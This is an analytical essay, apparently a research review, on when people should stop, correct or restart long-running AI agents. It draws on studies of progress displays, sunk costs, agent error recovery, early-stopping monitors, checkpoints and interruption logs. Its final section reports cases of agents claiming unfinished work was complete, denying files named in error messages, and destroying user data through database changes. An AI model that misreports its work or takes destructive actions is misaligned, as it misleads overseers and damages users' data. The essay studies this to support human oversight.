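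Users also penalise a poor result too late to cancel the run, and only if they recognise that it is poor. Everyone on the dating site could judge the photo immediately, but a user with a polished report on air pollution may take longer to see that it answers the wrong question. Until then, the visible effort may improve the user's opinion of the agent.

A later paper, *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, tested the idea in food service with two field experiments and two laboratory experiments. When customers and employees could see each other, customers thought more highly of the service, but its quality and speed also improved. Their higher opinion was therefore partly deserved, which makes the paper a weaker test of the illusion.

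*A study on tolerable waiting time* (Nah, 2004) measured how long people would wait for a web page before abandoning it. Feedback during the download made them wait longer. But Nah put the tolerable wait at about two seconds, so the study tested reflexive impatience more than judgement about the work.

### An assistant that reports its steps

In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested progress updates from an AI agent. They had 45 people from a car company sit in a mock car and give spoken requests to an assistant. In one task, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, plan the route and add a charging stop if the battery would run low.

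Each participant tried two versions of the assistant. One gave an update about every five seconds, aloud and on a screen. The other showed "I am planning..." and stayed silent until it gave a fuller final answer. The tasks took 26 or 45 seconds, and participants did half of them while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

Both versions finished at the same time, but participants rated the one with updates 1.2 points faster on a 7-point scale. For the 45-second tasks, the average speed rating was 5.0 with updates and 3.6 without. Trust rose by about 0.3 points out of 7, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. Workload fell by about 4 points out of 100, mainly because participants were less frustrated, although Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the updates to increase it.

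The researchers did not measure quitting. The assistant was also a scripted prototype that made no mistakes, so participants had no errors to catch and their added trust did no harm. The same updates might raise trust just as much in an assistant that had picked the wrong address. Participants who heard "I have found the address" would have had the information they needed to object, but also a reason to think nothing was wrong.

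In interviews afterwards, participants said the assistant could tell them less once it had proved reliable. They wanted more detail when a request was ambiguous or a mistake would be serious, and one said that "with emails, a lot can go wrong". Showing less over time would suit drivers who are tired of hearing about routine steps. But if the assistant first fails after a long run of successes, the display will be showing the least detail at that point.

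### Progress bars in online surveys

Surveys provide better evidence about quitting because respondents can leave at any time. *Where Am I?* (Villar, Callegaro and Yang, 2013) combined 32 randomised comparisons of surveys with and without a progress indicator. Some indicators moved steadily, some exaggerated early progress and then slowed down, and others started slowly and sped up. The last column below applies each result to a survey that 20% of respondents would abandon without an indicator.

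| Type of bar | Comparisons | Change in the odds of dropping out | Dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 18 | Up 7% (not significant) | 21% |
| Fast, then slow | 7 | Down about 20% | 17% |
| Slow, then fast | 7 | Up 56% | 28% |

The result for bars that start fast is less certain than it appears in the table, because it became statistically significant only after the researchers removed one unusual study. The harm from bars that start slowly was significant with or without that study.

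Steady bars did not keep people in the survey, although many survey designers expect them to. Where respondents had been promised a small reward for finishing, a steady bar increased the odds of dropping out by 17%, again excluding two unusual studies. People may like a bar even if it doesn't help them finish. In one survey that Villar and colleagues cite, 77% of respondents chose to have one.

The researchers suggest that respondents use the bar to estimate how much effort remains and keep reconsidering whether finishing is worth it. Encouraging early feedback leads them to continue, and discouraging early feedback leads them to quit.

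This reasoning applies only partly to agents. The surveys typically took around 20 minutes, about as long as a deep-research run, but the respondents did all the work. When a progress bar showed that most of the survey remained, quitting saved them the remaining work. An agent's user can do something else while the agent runs, so slow progress may make them stop watching the display without making them cancel.

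The response to false progress is more likely to carry over to agents. Two of the three kinds of progress bar misstated how far people had come, and people responded to the progress they saw. Agent products rarely show a percentage, but a checklist can accidentally misstate progress too. In Nielsen's example of a plan with 80 trivial steps and 20 heavy ones, an agent that does the trivial steps first will appear to progress quickly, then slow down. If users respond as survey-takers did, the fast start would make them less likely to cancel in the early minutes, when stopping a bad run saves the most.

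### Nearness to the end

People may also keep going because the end is close. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) tried to separate this motive from the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue because of what one has already spent. Earlier experiments had mixed the two by describing, for example, a project that had used 90% of its budget and was 90% complete.

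They asked 582 business students to imagine running a company that was developing a material to hide submarines from sonar. The scenarios varied how much of a $10 million budget the company had spent, how complete the project was, and whether a competitor's product was better or worse. Students gave the probability that they would authorise the next million dollars. That probability averaged 60% when the project was 10% complete and 72% when it was 90% complete. The amount already spent had no significant effect.

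A second experiment with 226 students gave everyone the bad news that a competitor had a better product. The average probability of authorising the next million was:

| Already spent | Project 10% complete | Project 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million | 39% | 58% |

Conlon and Garland suggest that finishing a project can replace the original goal, which here was profit. The students might also have had a sounder reason to continue. The scenarios did not give the remaining cost, and a project that is 90% complete should need less money to finish, although that is a poor reason to complete a product that nobody will buy.

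Students still responded to bad news. In the first experiment, learning that the competitor's product was better rather than worse reduced the probability of spending the next million from 77% to 54%, a larger change than completion produced. Students whose project was nearly complete also saw the competitor as less of a threat, which could mean that people near the end of a project discount warnings, but that difference was not significant in the second experiment.

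The same two researchers repeated the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. *Too Close to Quit* (1998) reports "overwhelming support" for the importance of completion and no typical sunk cost effect. This answers the concern that only inexperienced students behave this way. But the study again measured what people intended to do, so it doesn't show how they behave when their own money or working day is at stake.

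In the congestion-charge run, the completion effect would make a user reluctant to stop an agent that had ticked off three of its four cities, even after noticing that its work on all three was about air pollution. The students had no reason to doubt the completion figure in their scenarios, which came from an engineering department, but an agent writes its own checklist, so the three ticks could measure progress towards the wrong report. However, the students were in charge of the project and imagined spending millions, while the agent's user may lose only a few dollars and has less reason to feel committed.

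Waiting can also be the better choice near the end, when stopping saves little.

### Time already spent waiting

Sunk costs did matter when people spent time instead of imaginary money. In *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish, 2021), participants had 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips, each after a wait of 2 to 30 seconds. They could skip a clip, or accept it and watch a download bar count down. They could also quit during the countdown and move on to the next clip.

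When the remaining wait was the same, people were less likely to quit if they had already waited longer. This was found among participants who otherwise behaved economically, accepting short waits and skipping long ones. In a second version of the task, participants also had to click a button whenever it changed colour, every 7 to 10 seconds. In that version, the time they had already waited no longer affected their decisions.

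Kazinka and colleagues conclude that time already spent affects people's decisions only if they are paying attention to it. If this applies to agents, a user who has watched a run for 20 minutes may find it harder to abandon than one who spent those 20 minutes in a meeting. But the experiment can't confirm this, because the countdown paused whenever participants switched to another browser tab, so they could be distracted during the wait but not absent from it.

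In some tasks of this kind, people seldom quit a wait once they have accepted it. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, participants moved through a virtual world and chose which loading bars to wait for. They quit only 0.7% of the waits they had accepted, and 62 of 296 people quit at least one in their first session. In both tasks, though, participants knew the length of the wait before accepting it, and the bar told them nothing new about the reward, so they had little reason to change their minds. An agent's trace can show a good reason to cancel at any minute of the run, if the reader notices it.

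### Reassurance and information

Nielsen writes that people waiting hours for an AI system wonder, "Is it working? Going the right direction?" Almost any moving display can show that the system is working, but people need to see some of the content of the work to judge its direction. The labor illusion suggests that people may assume a busy agent is competent and going in the right direction.

When a progress display reassures users, they cancel fewer runs out of impatience, whether those runs are going well or badly. Users also cancel more of the bad runs if they notice signs of trouble in the display. Adding a display can therefore reduce total cancellations even if users are catching more failures.

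Suppose that 40 of every 100 runs are going to fail. Users who see only a spinner stop a quarter of all runs out of impatience, at the same rate for failing and successful runs. Users who see a full trace are reassured and stop only a tenth out of impatience, or four failing runs and six successful ones. They also stop some of the other 36 failing runs because they see an error in the trace. The table compares users who catch nine of those 36 with users who catch three. All the numbers are made up, and they leave out successful runs that users stop because they misread the trace.

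| | Spinner | Trace, nine errors caught | Trace, three errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Successful runs stopped | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| All stops | 25 | 19 | 13 |

With either trace, users cancel less often and make fewer mistaken stops. But they stop more failing runs than before only if the trace helps them catch more than six of the 36. If it helps them catch fewer than six, reassurance makes them wait through more failures than the trace helps them catch.

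The effect depends on what the display shows. A timer, an animation or a growing count of websites mostly reassures users. A list of the agent's decisions, like Sidecar's, also reassures them but gives them something to disagree with.

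## When a visible error justifies stopping the run

A user who asked about traffic and sees "nitrogen dioxide Stockholm" in the activity list has found an error. Whether to stop depends on how likely the run still is to succeed, and on what the user would lose by waiting or by starting again. Agents correct many of their own errors, and a new run can fail too.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

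*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from errors without help. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 marked errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents operating browsers and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%). Two AI models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked them.

In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake on the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to resume the search. A user who looked while "SEA" was in the address bar would have seen a real error that the agent was about to correct.

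The median recovery took two steps in one set of tasks, which mixed browser and desktop work, and three steps in a second set on live websites. The slowest took 78 steps. Waiting briefly before cancelling therefore usually uses little compute and helps the user judge whether the agent will recover. In the first set, agents eventually recovered from 55% of errors. If half of those recoveries came within two steps, an error that is still there after two steps has only about a 38% chance of recovery.

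On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. GPT-5 recovered from 33% on the live websites, but its tasks and software were different. All these models date from 2025 or early 2026. The improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that current agents recover more often, although the errors they still make may be harder to correct.

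After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of later errors of other types. They may have reused what they learned, or some types of error may be easy to fix. Either way, a user who has seen the agent fix a similar mistake has some reason to wait.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether a program could predict recovery at the moment an error occurred, using the task and up to five recent steps. Their published results imply that their best method was right about 75% of the time on 238 errors. Always predicting recovery would have been right about 61% of the time. When the method predicted that an error would persist, it was wrong about three times in ten. The researchers also told the program which step contained the error, an advantage that a person watching would not have.

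### Recovering from an error and completing the task

An agent can fix an error and still fail the task. Duan and colleagues compared the outcomes of 727 runs that contained at least one error:

| Errors the agent recovered from | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60% |
| Some | 18% |
| None | 21% |

Four in ten runs failed even though the agent had recovered from every marked error. About a fifth succeeded with no recovery, presumably because some errors didn't affect the result. Partial recovery was no better than none, so seeing an agent fix one mistake is little reassurance if another remains.

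These figures give a rough estimate of a run's chance of success after a visible error. If the error is the only one in the run and the agent has a 55% chance of recovering from it, the chance of completing the task is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.21, or about 0.42. The estimate is rough because the completion rates include runs with several errors and tasks of different difficulty.

### A rule for stopping

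A simple rule can combine these chances with the costs. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. All costs are in minutes of the user's time:

- p is the chance that the run still succeeds.
- R is the expected cost of getting the result by restarting.
- c is the cost of waiting until the run ends.
- h is the expected harm the agent does in the meantime.

Stopping now costs R. Waiting costs c + h, and if the run fails, the user must pay R as well, so the expected cost of waiting is

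c + h + (1 − p)R.

This is more than R, and stopping is the better choice, when

c + h > pR.

Suppose the agent can do no harm (h = 0) and the run has 20 minutes left. Restarting would take 5 minutes to rewrite the request and 30 minutes to run. One user watches the whole time. Another does other work during the run and counts each minute of waiting as a tenth of a minute of their time.

| | User who watches | User who is away |
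|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting, c | 20 | 2 |
| Cost of restarting, R | 5 + 30 = 35 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Stop if p is below | 0.57 | 0.25 |

If p is 0.42, as in the rough estimate, the user who is watching should stop the run and the user who is away should let it continue, even though both have seen the same error. Rewriting the request would take either user five minutes of work, but waiting takes almost none of the second user's time. Leaving a run unattended therefore also gives the user less reason to cancel over the errors they do notice.

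The threshold falls as the run nears its end. With 5 minutes left, it is 0.14 for the user who is watching and 0.06 for the user who is away. The rule includes only future losses, so it excludes time already spent waiting, even though that time can make people reluctant to quit.

Harm can reverse the result. Suppose the agent is sending invitations, with a 5% chance of a mistake that would take two hours to fix, so h is 6 minutes. The threshold for the user who watches rises to 26/35, or 0.74. For the user who is away it rises to 8/8, so they should stop unless the run is certain to succeed. Being away reduces the time a user loses by waiting, but not the damage. These thresholds assume that a new run would be safe. If it carried the same risk, R would also rise by 6 minutes, and the thresholds would be 0.63 for the user who watches and 0.57 for the user who is away.

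### Signs that a run will not recover

To use the rule, a person has to estimate p from what is on the screen. In a blog post, *Long-running coding agents*, the programmer Hall (2026) advises against judging a run by elapsed time. After twenty minutes, an agent may be rightly working through a slow test, or it may be stuck "alternating between two incompatible implementations". Hall checks for progress against a fixed plan and inspects the run if the agent can't describe what has changed since the last checkpoint.

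Fatal errors tend to become visible late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) identified three moments in 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. Half the runs had made the decisive error by step 7. The median point after which the agent never recovered was about step 12, and the first outward sign of trouble came at about step 16. So in many failed runs, the user would have seen nothing wrong while the agent could still have recovered.

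These medians come only from runs that failed, so they don't show that every error visible at step 16 is fatal. Together with the ReInBench results, they suggest that slips, such as a click in the wrong field, differ from early misjudgements that stay hidden. Agents often fix slips within a few steps. Misreading the congestion question is a hidden misjudgement, because the agent won't get an error message when it looks up something other than the traffic figures the user wanted.

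The user can also ask the agent whether it can still finish. *BAGEN* (2026) had models estimate this during a task and stopped the run when the answer was "impossible". This saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent that says it can't finish is therefore worth taking seriously. But an agent that has misread the question could truthfully say it is on course to finish, even though its report would answer the wrong question.

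### Whether a restart would do better

R is hard to estimate because the new run may fail as well. If each attempt takes 35 minutes and has an independent 50% chance of success, the user needs two attempts on average, so R is 70 minutes. The user who watches should stop only if p is below 0.29, so a run with a 0.42 chance of success is worth waiting for. Someone who would give up rather than try again can replace R in the rule with the value of the result to them.

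Several studies have tested programs that monitor coding agents and stop them early. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs to calculate what would have happened if a program had stopped unpromising attempts and used the remaining budget for new ones. Letting the first attempt continue solved more problems and used fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold.

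One reason is that the monitors couldn't tell good attempts from bad ones early enough. After 20,000 tokens, most agents in the main collection had already run a test, and a third had edited code. Yet a trained model did no better than chance at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same problem. The other reason is that a restart loses everything the agent has learned about the code. The new attempt also had to fit within the remaining budget, a limit many users don't face.

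Monitors can look much better than this in ordinary tests by recognizing hard tasks rather than failing runs, a difference that also matters to human viewers. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that the same agent tried ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor based only on which task is harder scores 0.90, where chance is 0.50, without using data from any of the runs. It cannot predict which attempt at the harder task will succeed.

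In comparisons of attempts at the same task, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that these scores would need to reach roughly 0.84 to 0.93 for early stopping to be worthwhile under a fixed budget. Predictions improved later in the run. A user who sees an agent struggling early may likewise be learning that the task is hard, in which case a second agent will probably struggle too.

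Wang and colleagues studied restarting stopped agents with the same request. Of every 100 runs by the larger Qwen model, their monitor's loose setting stopped 23 that were failing and 16 that would have succeeded. After restarting, between four and five of the 23 succeeded, but between four and five of the 16 failed. Overall success rose from 66.6% to 66.8%, while token use rose 18%.

Success rose to 71.8% when the new agent could look at the stopped agent's code edits and choose whether to use them, although token use rose by 44%. The new agent did not receive the old conversation, because the researchers had noticed that summaries of the failed attempt led it to follow the same faulty reasoning. Someone restarting the congestion research could similarly pass on the useful studies and leave out the discussion of air pollution.

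In these experiments, the restarted agent was given the same instructions. A user who stops a run because the agent misread the question can rewrite the request and remove the cause of the failure. Their restart should therefore do better than those in the experiments, which makes a misunderstanding one of the best reasons to stop early.

Watching has a cost of its own. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give the condition for a monitor to lower the cost of each solved task:

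g > m + r,

where g is the share of running costs that stopping saves, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. They tested a small, cheap monitor on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. On one set of tasks, it caught only 5% of the failing runs but kept 99% of the successful ones, and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On a second, costlier set it saved 24%, but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded.

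Larger models were expensive to use as monitors. On the first set of tasks, checks by GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, while the runs would have cost $28.44 without any stopping. Someone who watches a 30-minute run from start to finish has a similar problem, since even a perfectly judged stop can save less time than they spend watching.

### Choosing when to check

A user can avoid most of that expense by looking only at chosen moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when those moments should be. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for jobs such as planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. When the result was wrong, they usually went through the same four stages:

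1. **Confirm.** The user compares the final screen with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it is wrong, they go back to the beginning and read through the steps until they find the first error.
3. **Correct.** They tell the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo.** They wait while the agent repeats the work from the faulty step onwards.

The model assumes that each step has a known chance of being right and that after one mistake every later step is wrong. Each extra checkpoint requires one more confirmation from the user, but it shortens the diagnosis, because the user only has to go back to the last checkpoint, and it limits how much the agent has to redo.

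If a task has ten 20-second steps and an error at step 2, a user who checks only at the end waits three minutes while the agent redoes nine steps. A user who checks after step 5 waits 80 seconds while it redoes four. If the error is at step 9, the agent redoes two steps in either case. The earlier check then saves only some reading, because the user can start looking for the error at step 6.

To place the checkpoints, the model calculates the expected time T(i, j) for a user who has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check at step j:

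T(i, j) = confirmation + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [diagnosis + correction + redo + T\*(m − 1)].

Here P(no error) is the product of the chances that each step from i + 1 to j is right. The sum covers every step m at which the first error could occur, and T\*(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k over all choices of later checkpoints. The program works backwards from the last step, trying every possible next checkpoint and keeping the quickest.

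Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's checkpoints, a task took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving depended on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Change in total time with checkpoints |
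|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

People preferred the checkpoints by 39 to 7, with two undecided. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because there were fewer steps to consider.

The experiment's design favoured checkpoints. Each participant did three pairs of tasks, with checkpoints in only one task of each pair, and the researchers had put an error in all six tasks. The only task without an error was not paired with another, so the comparison of times leaves out successful runs, in which extra checks save no time. Participants also had no other work to interrupt. Someone who needs ten minutes to get back to a report after answering a checkpoint would lose far more than the 36 seconds saved.

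The model also requires a clear difference between right and wrong, and the agent's accuracy at each step, which users rarely know. It accounts only for time. Zhou and colleagues recommend a compulsory check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, which matches the effect of h in the stopping rule.

A simpler method is to check at the same point in every run. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a system that gives a coding agent guidance on its plan just before its first edit to the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong. For the congestion research, a comparable point would be after the agent has listed its searches and before it reads the studies. A glance at the list could reveal the misunderstanding before the agent has done much work based on it.

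### Correcting the agent without stopping it

In the checkpoint model, the user can correct the agent and keep the sound part of its work instead of waiting or restarting. *When Users Change Their Mind* tested how well six AI models handle such corrections. The researchers took 165 web tasks, in areas such as online shopping and maps, and rewrote each request to make it incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. When the agent was 60% of the way through its original course, a message supplied the missing detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew the extra condition.

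The table shows how often two of the models completed the task the user finally wanted, calculated from the published counts.

| Message during the run | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with message | Claude Sonnet 4.5, without → with message |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing detail | 13% → 55% | 13% → 44% |
| Corrects a mistake | 2% → 54% | 4% → 41% |
| Withdraws a condition | 30% → 52% | 26% → 39% |

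Correcting a mistake is the benchmark case closest to the congestion-charge example, although the mistake is the user's in the benchmark and the agent's in the example. The models almost never succeeded without the correction message, while Opus succeeded slightly more than half the time with it. Most agents that adapted did so within about ten actions, so a user can soon see whether a correction has worked.

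In one of the failures, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. The agent can acknowledge such a message and still leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so its answer compares the wrong journeys. A user who corrects the congestion research should therefore check that the next searches are about traffic, rather than rely on the agent saying it will change course.

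The timing of the message made only a modest difference to these two models. When the researchers added a missing detail 20% of the way through, Opus and Sonnet both succeeded 47% of the time. At 80%, Opus succeeded 57% of the time and Sonnet 42%. The researchers compared these runs with ones that never received the message, but not with fresh runs given the right request from the start, so their results don't show whether correcting an agent works better than restarting it. One of the developers interviewed in 2025 had concluded from experience that correcting doesn't work better.

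A correction can also spoil a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) calls it a recovery when an intervention turns a failure into a success, and a disruption when it does the opposite. If f is the share of runs that would fail, r the share of those that the intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts, then intervening in every run helps only if

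f × r > (1 − f) × d.

For agents built on one model, the researchers put the break-even failure rate at 74%, which means that intervening was nearly three times as likely to disrupt a run that would have succeeded as to rescue one that would have failed. These agents failed 85% of the time without help, so intervening did no damage overall, but it would have with agents that failed less than 74% of the time.

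Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave two coding agents advice from a stronger model mid-run. The weaker agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, but the better agent's fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. In both studies the advice came from software. A user's correction is more likely to be worth the interruption, because users can base it on what they wanted.

Some products let users send a correction without halting the agent. In Claude Code, a message sent during a run joins a queue, and the agent reads it after its current tools finish, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An interruption discards the rest of the agent's current turn. The handbook recommends queued messages for changes that aren't urgent, such as a different order for the findings, and interruptions when the agent crosses a boundary, such as by writing outside the permitted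 folder. A queued message is enough for the misread question if the agent is only reading, because a few more seconds of reading about air pollution do no harm.

The stopping rule also applies when the user can correct the agent instead of restarting it. Let k be the time it takes to write the correction and wait for the agent to finish, q the chance that the corrected run succeeds, and R the time a restart takes. Ignoring harm, correcting the agent takes k + (1 − q)R on average, so it is better than restarting when qR > k.

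Suppose the user is watching the congestion research and would need 25 minutes to restart it, including two to rewrite the request. At minute five, the agent has done little worth keeping. Writing a correction takes a minute and the corrected run another 20, so correcting is better only if q is above 21/25, or 0.84. At minute fifteen, the agent may have collected studies that also contain traffic counts, so the corrected run would need only ten more minutes. The threshold is then 11/25, or 0.44. If the agent took corrections as well as Opus did in the web tasks, where it had a 54% success rate, the user would do better to restart at minute five but correct at minute fifteen.

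## How often people stop agents, and why

Records of real sessions show how often people interrupt agents, but seldom whether they should have. The best records come from coding, where users interrupt about one in every 11 to 22 turns. Each turn is a single run.

### Interruptions in Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent take every action without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

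The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds. Anthropic's post gives no separate interruption rate for turns of 45 minutes or more, which most resemble a deep-research run.

Anthropic had its Claude model read 500,000 interruptions, each with the surrounding session, and group similar reasons for interrupting. The last column below is an interpretation, not part of Anthropic's results.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | What could have prompted it |
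|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | An error on the screen, or a detail the user had just remembered |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | The elapsed time, or more activity than the task seemed to need |
| The user had received enough help | 7% | A useful partial result |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | A useful partial result |
| To change the requirements | 5% | A new idea |

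These reasons cover 68% of the interruptions. Claude inferred the reasons from the sessions, and nobody asked the users. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they stopped the agent to add context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

Stopping an agent because it seems slow involves some guesswork. One person interviewed by Pu and colleagues said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

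Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of these stops, the most common purpose was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Such questions help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, which the agent in the congestion-charge example did not.

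### Whether experienced users watch more closely

Anthropic concludes that the rise in interruptions alongside automatic approval "indicates some form of active monitoring". On this view, experienced users no longer check every action but watch the work and step in when necessary. This must be partly true, because a user who never looked at the screen could hardly correct the agent. But interruptions could have risen from 5% to 9% without anyone watching more closely.

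The approval setting alone could cause part of the increase in interruptions. A new user who sees a bad command can refuse it when the agent asks for permission. Once that user turns on automatic approval, they can stop the same command only by interrupting, so they will interrupt more often even if they watch no more closely than before. Anthropic gives this as a reason why new users rarely interrupt.

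Longer turns would have a similar effect, because they leave more time for an interruption. Suppose people interrupt at a constant rate of λ per minute. The chance that they interrupt a turn that would otherwise last t minutes is

1 − e^(−λt).

The chance that a person stops the agent during a turn rises from 5% to 9% if the turn lasts about 1.84 times as long, for example 83 seconds instead of 45. Automatic approval makes longer turns practical, but the post doesn't break down turn length by user experience level, so the size of this effect is unknown.

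Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. In Anthropic's data, people interrupt complex tasks more often than simple ones.

New and experienced users also differ in more than experience. Anthropic's approval figures cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the post appeared five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The new users include many people who would never use the product that much, and those who found it disappointing may have left before becoming experienced. So some of the difference between the groups could have existed from the start.

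Finally, some people interrupt when they return to the screen. A developer who has been answering email comes back, sees the agent repeating a failed test, and stops it. The log entry is the same as if the developer had been watching the whole time. Being away makes little difference in a 45-second turn, but in a 23-minute run it could mean stopping the agent at minute 20 instead of minute five.

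Interruptions also depend on how well the agent works. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A change in the number of interventions therefore does not prove that users are watching the agent more or less closely.

A later product change could help separate these explanations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that most subscription plans now start in auto mode, so new users on those plans no longer begin by approving each action. If they interrupt about 9% of turns from their first week, the approval setting probably explains much of the earlier increase. If they start at 5% and interrupt more as they gain experience, Anthropic's interpretation becomes more plausible.

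### Interruptions in public coding sessions

Outside researchers can check some of this with *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding sessions first released in April 2026. By September it held almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to log their work in public code repositories. About 69% of these used Claude Code.

Developers interrupted 4.5% of turns. The rate stayed fairly steady from January to September, and ranged from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the final code the agent had written. The overall rate is close to that of Anthropic's new users, although these developers adopted a new logging tool early and so are unlikely to be beginners. Anthropic's experienced users interrupted 9% of turns. The difference may come from the tasks or from how the two studies count turns, but it is a reason not to treat 9% as typical of experienced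 developers everywhere.

In one session, a developer asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project, but the agent started running installation commands instead. The developer interrupted it and resent the original request word for word. The problem was plain from the display, since editing a text file doesn't require installing anything. Because the two requests were identical, the log doesn't show whether the developer saw this as cancelling one run and starting another or as correcting the same run.

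Many interruptions came just after the agent finished planning, before it started work. The step that ends planning was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as developers redirecting the agent before it changes any code. A finished plan is short and stays on the screen long enough to read. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve the plan, so some of these interruptions may have come from people who returned to answer that request and rejected the plan, rather than from people who were already watching.

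Developers let the agent finish and then objected in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. This is understandable, since the median Claude Code turn takes only about 20 seconds.

The 45.7% figure is rough because an AI model classified the developers' messages. In a test on 100 messages, the model agreed with human experts on 79 about whether the message was pushback. The definition of pushback also includes developers changing their minds, so pushback doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. The interruption rate is more reliable because the logs record interruptions directly.

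The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues give a call to a special question-asking tool as their example of such a stop. If they counted only these calls, they would have missed questions the agent wrote as ordinary text, which could explain at least part of the difference from Anthropic's findings.

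SWE-chat also contains some interruptions that look like true cancellations. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. This doesn't show that those runs were failing, because the ratings came from an AI model that was told to weigh the ending heavily and treat an abrupt stop as a bad sign. Cancelling a promising run would therefore have lowered its rating.

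Other cancellations are missing from the collection because the logging tool stores a session only when the developer saves code from it. If a developer stops a run and discards all its work, neither the run nor the interruption is recorded, which affects the interruption rate. The missing sessions could also affect the average success rating, which Baumann and colleagues calculate would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100 if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and deserved a rating of zero.

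### How developers discover trouble

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 coding sessions for moments when the developer objected to something the agent had done. The April version of SWE-chat supplied 28% of the sessions, so the results are not fully independent of that dataset. The rest came from developers who had published their chat histories with another tool. An AI model found 16,118 such moments, and two experts confirmed about 93% of a sample.

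In the published examples, developers often learned of a problem by using the agent's work. One developer asked an agent to confirm that every part of a feature was complete and working, and the agent reported that all ten tasks were done. The developer then tried to add an extra network address and got an error because the database had no column for it. In another session, an agent insisted that the files named in an error message didn't exist in the project. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors in the same files.

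A list of the agent's actions would not have helped either developer much. Both found the fault by testing the agent's claim, which they could do only after the agent had made it. This fits the large share of episodes, mentioned earlier, in which the agent had misreported its own work.

Occasionally an error message appeared in time to prevent damage. One developer asked an agent to help add passwordless login to a service. The agent changed the configuration of the user account database and, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data. On a later attempt, an error showed that the agent's next changes would have deleted the database again, so the developer told it to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

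In 90.5% of the episodes, developers lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Finding most of these errors late wastes time but does little other harm. Agents working from the command line were more likely to affect things beyond the code, for example by publishing the wrong page to a live website.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the problems visibly resolved within a session required the developer to object. This is weak evidence that agents seldom correct themselves, because the data didn't include mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained. The figure also covers only the 9% of episodes that had a visible resolution.

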